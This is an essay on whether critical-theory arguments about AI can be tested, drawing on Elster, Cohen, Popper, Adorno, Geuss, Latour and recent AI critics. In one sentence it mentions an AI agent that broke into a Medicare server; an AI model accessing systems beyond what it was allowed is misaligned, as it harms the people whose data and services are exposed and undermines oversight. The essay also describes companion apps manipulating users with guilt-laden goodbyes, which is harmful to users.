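Critics often say that AI exists because it serves capital. Taken literally, this explains AI by effects that come after it, which philosophers call functional explanation. Biologists can use it because natural selection links the effect back to the cause. Hearts that pumped well kept animals alive, and those animals had offspring with similar hearts.

In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who worked on Marx for years, argued that Marxists should give up functional explanation and learn from game theory instead. In *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, published in the London Review of Books, he accepted that functional explanations are sound if somebody can describe how the effects sustain the cause. But he complained that Marxist sociologists would notice that schools make children docile,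 which helps employers, and treat this as the reason schools exist. He thought Foucault and Bourdieu did something similar, finding oppression everywhere "even in the absence of identifiable oppressors". He exempted the argument about fetishism, which he admired as an early attempt to explain how an economy produces false beliefs about itself.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history in 1978, replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin could see that animals' features suited their surroundings too often for this to be chance, and they were right to connect the features with their usefulness, even though they didn't know how the connection worked. *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (Williams, 2004) quotes the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who also regarded functional explanations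 as a special kind of causal explanation that researchers can test against the facts.

Cohen's reply is sound, but few critics of AI have the kind of evidence it requires. The naturalists could compare thousands of species. A critic would similarly have to compare many technologies and show that those that help employers regularly appear, while equally workable alternatives without that benefit do not.

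The mechanism is much easier to name when there is one. Suppose the company behind a companion app tries five goodbye messages each month on randomly chosen users and keeps the one that gets the most people to stay. A year later, the app is full of guilt appeals. The monthly tests selected them for their effect on users, even if nobody at the company set out to manipulate anyone or knows why the messages work.

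Another claim is that companies sell AI companions because workers who confide in software don't organise. Employers might well benefit from this, but the company that sells the app earns nothing when workers don't organise, so the employers' benefit can't explain why it keeps selling. The claim would be stronger if an employer had bought the companion for its own staff and renewed the contract because complaints had fallen. Researchers could check this by finding out how the employer decided to renew.

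The historian David Noble did this kind of work on an earlier technology. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he compared two ways of automating machine tools in American factories after the Second World War. In the first, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part, then repeated them. In the second, called numerical control, engineers in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took power away from machinists. Historians can dispute the evidence, but Elster could not object to the form of the explanation, because Noble says who made the choice and what they wanted.

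Investors paid for much of AI's growth because they expected profits, so that growth doesn't need a functional explanation. Their expectations explain the funding, but not why training on large amounts of text worked as well as it did.

Elster wanted more than mechanisms. He wanted social scientists to explain large-scale facts entirely through the actions of individuals. Levine, Sober and Wright, in *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, accept the request for mechanisms but reject this further demand. They seem right about both. A firm that loses business to a cheaper rival loses it one customer at a time, but the difference in price explains the loss better than a list of the customers who left.

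### What would count against it?

Karl Popper recalled that the Marxists he knew as a young man in Vienna found proof of their theory on every page of the newspaper. He thought this was a weakness because it suggested nothing could count against the theory. Critics of AI can easily do the same. If a company opposes regulation, they say it is protecting its profits, and if it asks for regulation, they say it wants to keep out smaller rivals. Either explanation may be correct, but a theory that fits both outcomes equally well gets no support from either.

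Popper and Adorno discussed the methods of social science at a conference of German sociologists in Tübingen in 1961. Both thought that science depends on criticism. For Popper, this meant that researchers should propose answers to problems and try to refute them. Adorno wanted them to criticise society as well as one another's theories. He also argued that society is a whole that shapes every fact about it, so no single observation can test a claim about the whole. Habermas took Adorno's side, and the philosopher Hans Albert answered in 1964 that talking about "the whole" in this way protects a theory from any test. The argument lasted the rest of the decade and became known as the positivist dispute, although Popper and Albert denied that they were positivists.

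Adorno had a point about surveys. When people say whether they feel free to stop using a chatbot, they report a feeling that the company may have helped to produce. But critics still need evidence for their claims, so they should add other kinds, such as what people do when the service is down for a week.

Adorno sometimes looked for evidence. For *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), he and a team of psychologists at Berkeley designed a questionnaire, the F-scale, to measure how open people were to fascist ideas. Critics soon noticed that agreeing with any statement on it raised a person's score, so people who tend to agree with everything looked authoritarian. In 1981 the psychologist Bob Altemeyer published a scale that included statements worded the other way. Researchers could improve on Adorno's idea because he and his colleagues had stated it precisely enough for others to find the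 mistake.

Adorno's broader theory of society is harder to correct. Lichtenstein, in *Adorno, Marx, and abstract domination*, reports that Honneth thought Adorno based large claims on arbitrarily chosen texts and works of art, and reduced domination to the decisions of a few administrators. Lichtenstein also reports Seyla Benhabib's objection to projecting modern psychology back to the dawn of civilisation.

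Lichtenstein replies to Honneth by quoting Adorno and Horkheimer's own statement that social pressures impose the culture industry's plans on its managers. This is convincing as a reading of Adorno. Lichtenstein also insists, to his credit, that Adorno's theory has to explain something. But his own explanation relies on Marx's account of value as a product of abstract labour, which exposes Adorno to another objection, one that most economists consider fatal. Elster argued that nobody can define the amount of labour in a product when different kinds of skilled work go into it.

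### Who may say that a contented user is dominated?

Suppose a woman says she is happy with her companion app, and a critic tells her the company dominates her. The critic sounds presumptuous, and readers have often accused Marcuse of paternalism for similar reasons. But the critic could mean two things.

If the critic means domination in Pettit's sense, the claim is about the company's power to change or withdraw the user's companion at will. The user might agree with this claim and still be happy, so the critic doesn't need to know anything about her mind to make it.

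A critic makes a much bolder claim by saying that she is happy only because the company has shaped what she wants. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss discussed a way to test such claims that relies on her own judgment. On this view, a belief is ideological if people would give it up once they knew how they had come to hold it. Somebody could tell her that the app's tender goodbyes are there because they kept customers from leaving. If she then no longer wants them, the critic was right about her, but if she fully understands this and still likes them, the critic should count that as evidence against the claim. A critic who dismisses every such answer as further delusion has made the claim impossible to refute.

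The test has limits. Someone who depends on an AI companion may not want to think about how it works. Honneth also points out, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people suffer from injustices they haven't yet put into words. Critics can therefore reasonably raise a problem before anyone complains, but it is unreasonable to ignore what people say once they have heard the argument.

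*The (in)Actuality of the Frankfurt School's Critique* (Spurk, 2025) argues that people can become free only through their own efforts and that "imposed freedom" would be a new form of oppression. Spurk then wonders whether the whole approach is out of date, because the culture industry may have formed people so completely that nothing in them resists it. Geuss considered a society of truly contented slaves a nightmare and not a realistic possibility. Critics grew up in the same society as everyone else, so if that society's influence were complete, they would not have noticed it either.

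### Latour's doubts about critique

In 2004 Bruno Latour published an essay asking why critique had "run out of steam". He had spent much of his career showing how much work and persuasion it takes to establish a scientific fact. Then he read that a Republican strategist was advising politicians to stress scientific uncertainty about global warming. He was also struck by how closely conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks resembled what critical sociologists taught, since both began by distrusting the official account and looking for hidden powers. *What has become of critique?*, a defence of sociology against Latour, notes that he compared academic writing about power and discourse to conspiracy theory and named Bourdieu in particular.

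Something similar happens when critics respond to a warning about AI by asking only who benefits from it. In *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, Gane and Burrows (2026) write that talk of "AI safety" often helps justify private control of systems that affect the public. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence of whether the systems are safe. The agent that broke into the Medicare server was dangerous regardless of who gained from warnings about such agents.

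Latour also accused critics of changing their view of objects to suit their argument. In his account, critics say that people who value an object are merely projecting their wishes onto it, yet they treat objects and hidden forces as very powerful when explaining how people behave. Some writers treat chatbots this way, dismissing them as autocomplete while warning that they manipulate millions of people. The two claims can be compatible, since people lose money to slot machines that understand nothing. But anyone who makes both claims has to explain what the chatbot does to influence people, and calling it autocomplete doesn't explain that.

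*What has become of critique?* accepts that some sociologists have treated "society" as if it were a thing that could act, and recommends Latour's habit of close observation. But it argues that he gave up too much, because his methods are poorly suited to studying lasting inequality and concentrated power. The history of the tobacco industry supports this argument. Critics had long suspected that the companies knew more about the dangers of smoking than they admitted. In the 1990s, lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents that proved it. The critics' suspicion gave people a reason to demand the documents, which could also have proved the critics wrong.

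### When the technology changes

Some criticism of AI relied on a description of the technology that soon went out of date. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and called it a stochastic parrot. This was a reasonable warning about the models of the time, which often produced fluent nonsense. Much of the paper dealt with other problems, such as energy use and prejudice in training text. But many later writers took "stochastic parrot" to mean that models could only rearrange their training text and would soon stop improving.

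By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical statements that people had tried and failed to prove for decades, and computers had checked many of the proofs. Those proofs can't have been in the training text, because nobody had found them. Mathematicians also recombine familiar symbols and steps, so saying that the systems do this no longer identifies anything they can't do. No proof can settle the separate question of whether a model means anything by what it writes.

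Several critical arguments depended on the old description of AI systems. Critics who said employers were bluffing when they threatened to automate skilled work, because the software couldn't do it, need a new argument. So do those who expected the AI boom to end because models would stop improving, though it could still end because investors lose money. It is also harder to argue that a model's new results simply belong to the people whose writing it was trained on, though they helped make those results possible.

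Other arguments don't depend on whether AI systems are intelligent. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o whether or not the model understood anything, and a screening program that many employers share is just as hard to avoid if it is unintelligent. A few arguments have become stronger. The web firm had to adopt AI only because the technology worked, letting its rivals do the job in half the time, and unions have more to fear from a capable system than from one that only mimics language.

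In *What is AI criticism for?*, Carrigan thinks critics spend too much time being disgusted by the chatbot itself. They have replaced the industry's "machine-god-to-be" with a "grotesque computational vampire", while hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful. Carrigan admits to some doubts about the argument, but would like critics to focus on the economic system that produced chatbots and on helping people decide whether and how to use them. Their work would also last longer, because an analysis of who owns a model doesn't need rewriting every time the model improves.

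### Critical theory at Palantir

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, earned a doctorate from the University of Frankfurt in 2002 with a dissertation on aggression, jargon and culture. Palantir has since won a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially worth £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build an AI-based system for the American immigration agency ICE. Gane and Burrows also mention a picture of a Palantir meeting held beneath a portrait of Foucault, who wrote a history of surveillance. They conclude that companies have turned critical theory from a weapon into a "corporate aesthetic".

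Gane and Burrows find a similar borrowing on the far right. The blogger Curtis Yarvin uses the term "the cathedral" for the media, universities and officials who, he says, keep progressive opinion in place. Gane and Burrows compare this with the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser's account of how such institutions keep capitalism in place. Yarvin uses a similar analysis to argue against democracy.

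One dissertation and one portrait are weak evidence about an industry. Gane and Burrows do not claim that Karp's studies shaped Palantir's products, and they say their method traces affinities between ideas without proving causes. Similar caution is needed about the influence of their main subject, *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), which predicted that technology would let the rich escape taxes and democratic control. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, has called it the most influential book he has read. But in his preface to the 2020 edition, he sided with cryptocurrency and described AI as a centralising, "communist" technology. Gane and Burrows treat this as a provocation because he has invested heavily in AI. They are probably right to trust his investments more than his preface, but wanting to profit from AI doesn't show that he was following the book.

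Karp's career is still awkward for Horkheimer's claim that the aim of freeing people sets critical theory apart from other theories. An accurate account of how people come to accept control can help them resist it, but it can also help a company that sells the means of control. Critical theorists can fairly reply that doctors' knowledge of poisons has the same drawback. But then that aim belongs to those who use the theory, so it matters a great deal whether a works council can obtain and act on the analysis as easily as a chief executive can.

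Critique can also lose its force without any company absorbing it. Carrigan observes that many people can explain exactly how social media exploits their attention, and even look sophisticated for doing so, yet go on posting. Carrigan thinks much the same could happen with AI, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to lightly rewrite the essay that makes this point. But criticism of social media has had some effect. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the major platforms, after a campaign that relied mainly on claims about children's mental health, which both sides could debate using data.

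Critical theorists could make their claims about AI equally open to argument by saying in advance what would count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling AI an actor hides the people behind it | Readers hold the company just as responsible whichever word a report uses | Partly. Epstein and colleagues found that wording changed how people divided responsibility for a portrait |
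| AI companions make people less willing to turn to one another | Friends ask each other for help as often where nearly everyone has a companion as where hardly anyone does | Only among individual users, where the average effects were small |
| Competition forces firms to adopt AI | Similar firms that refuse it keep their customers and profits for years | Not directly. He and colleagues measured code, not lost customers |
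| Contented users would object if they knew how companies shape their wishes | Most users want the same things after learning how the product works | Barely. Sharma and colleagues found some users with regrets, but did not run this test |
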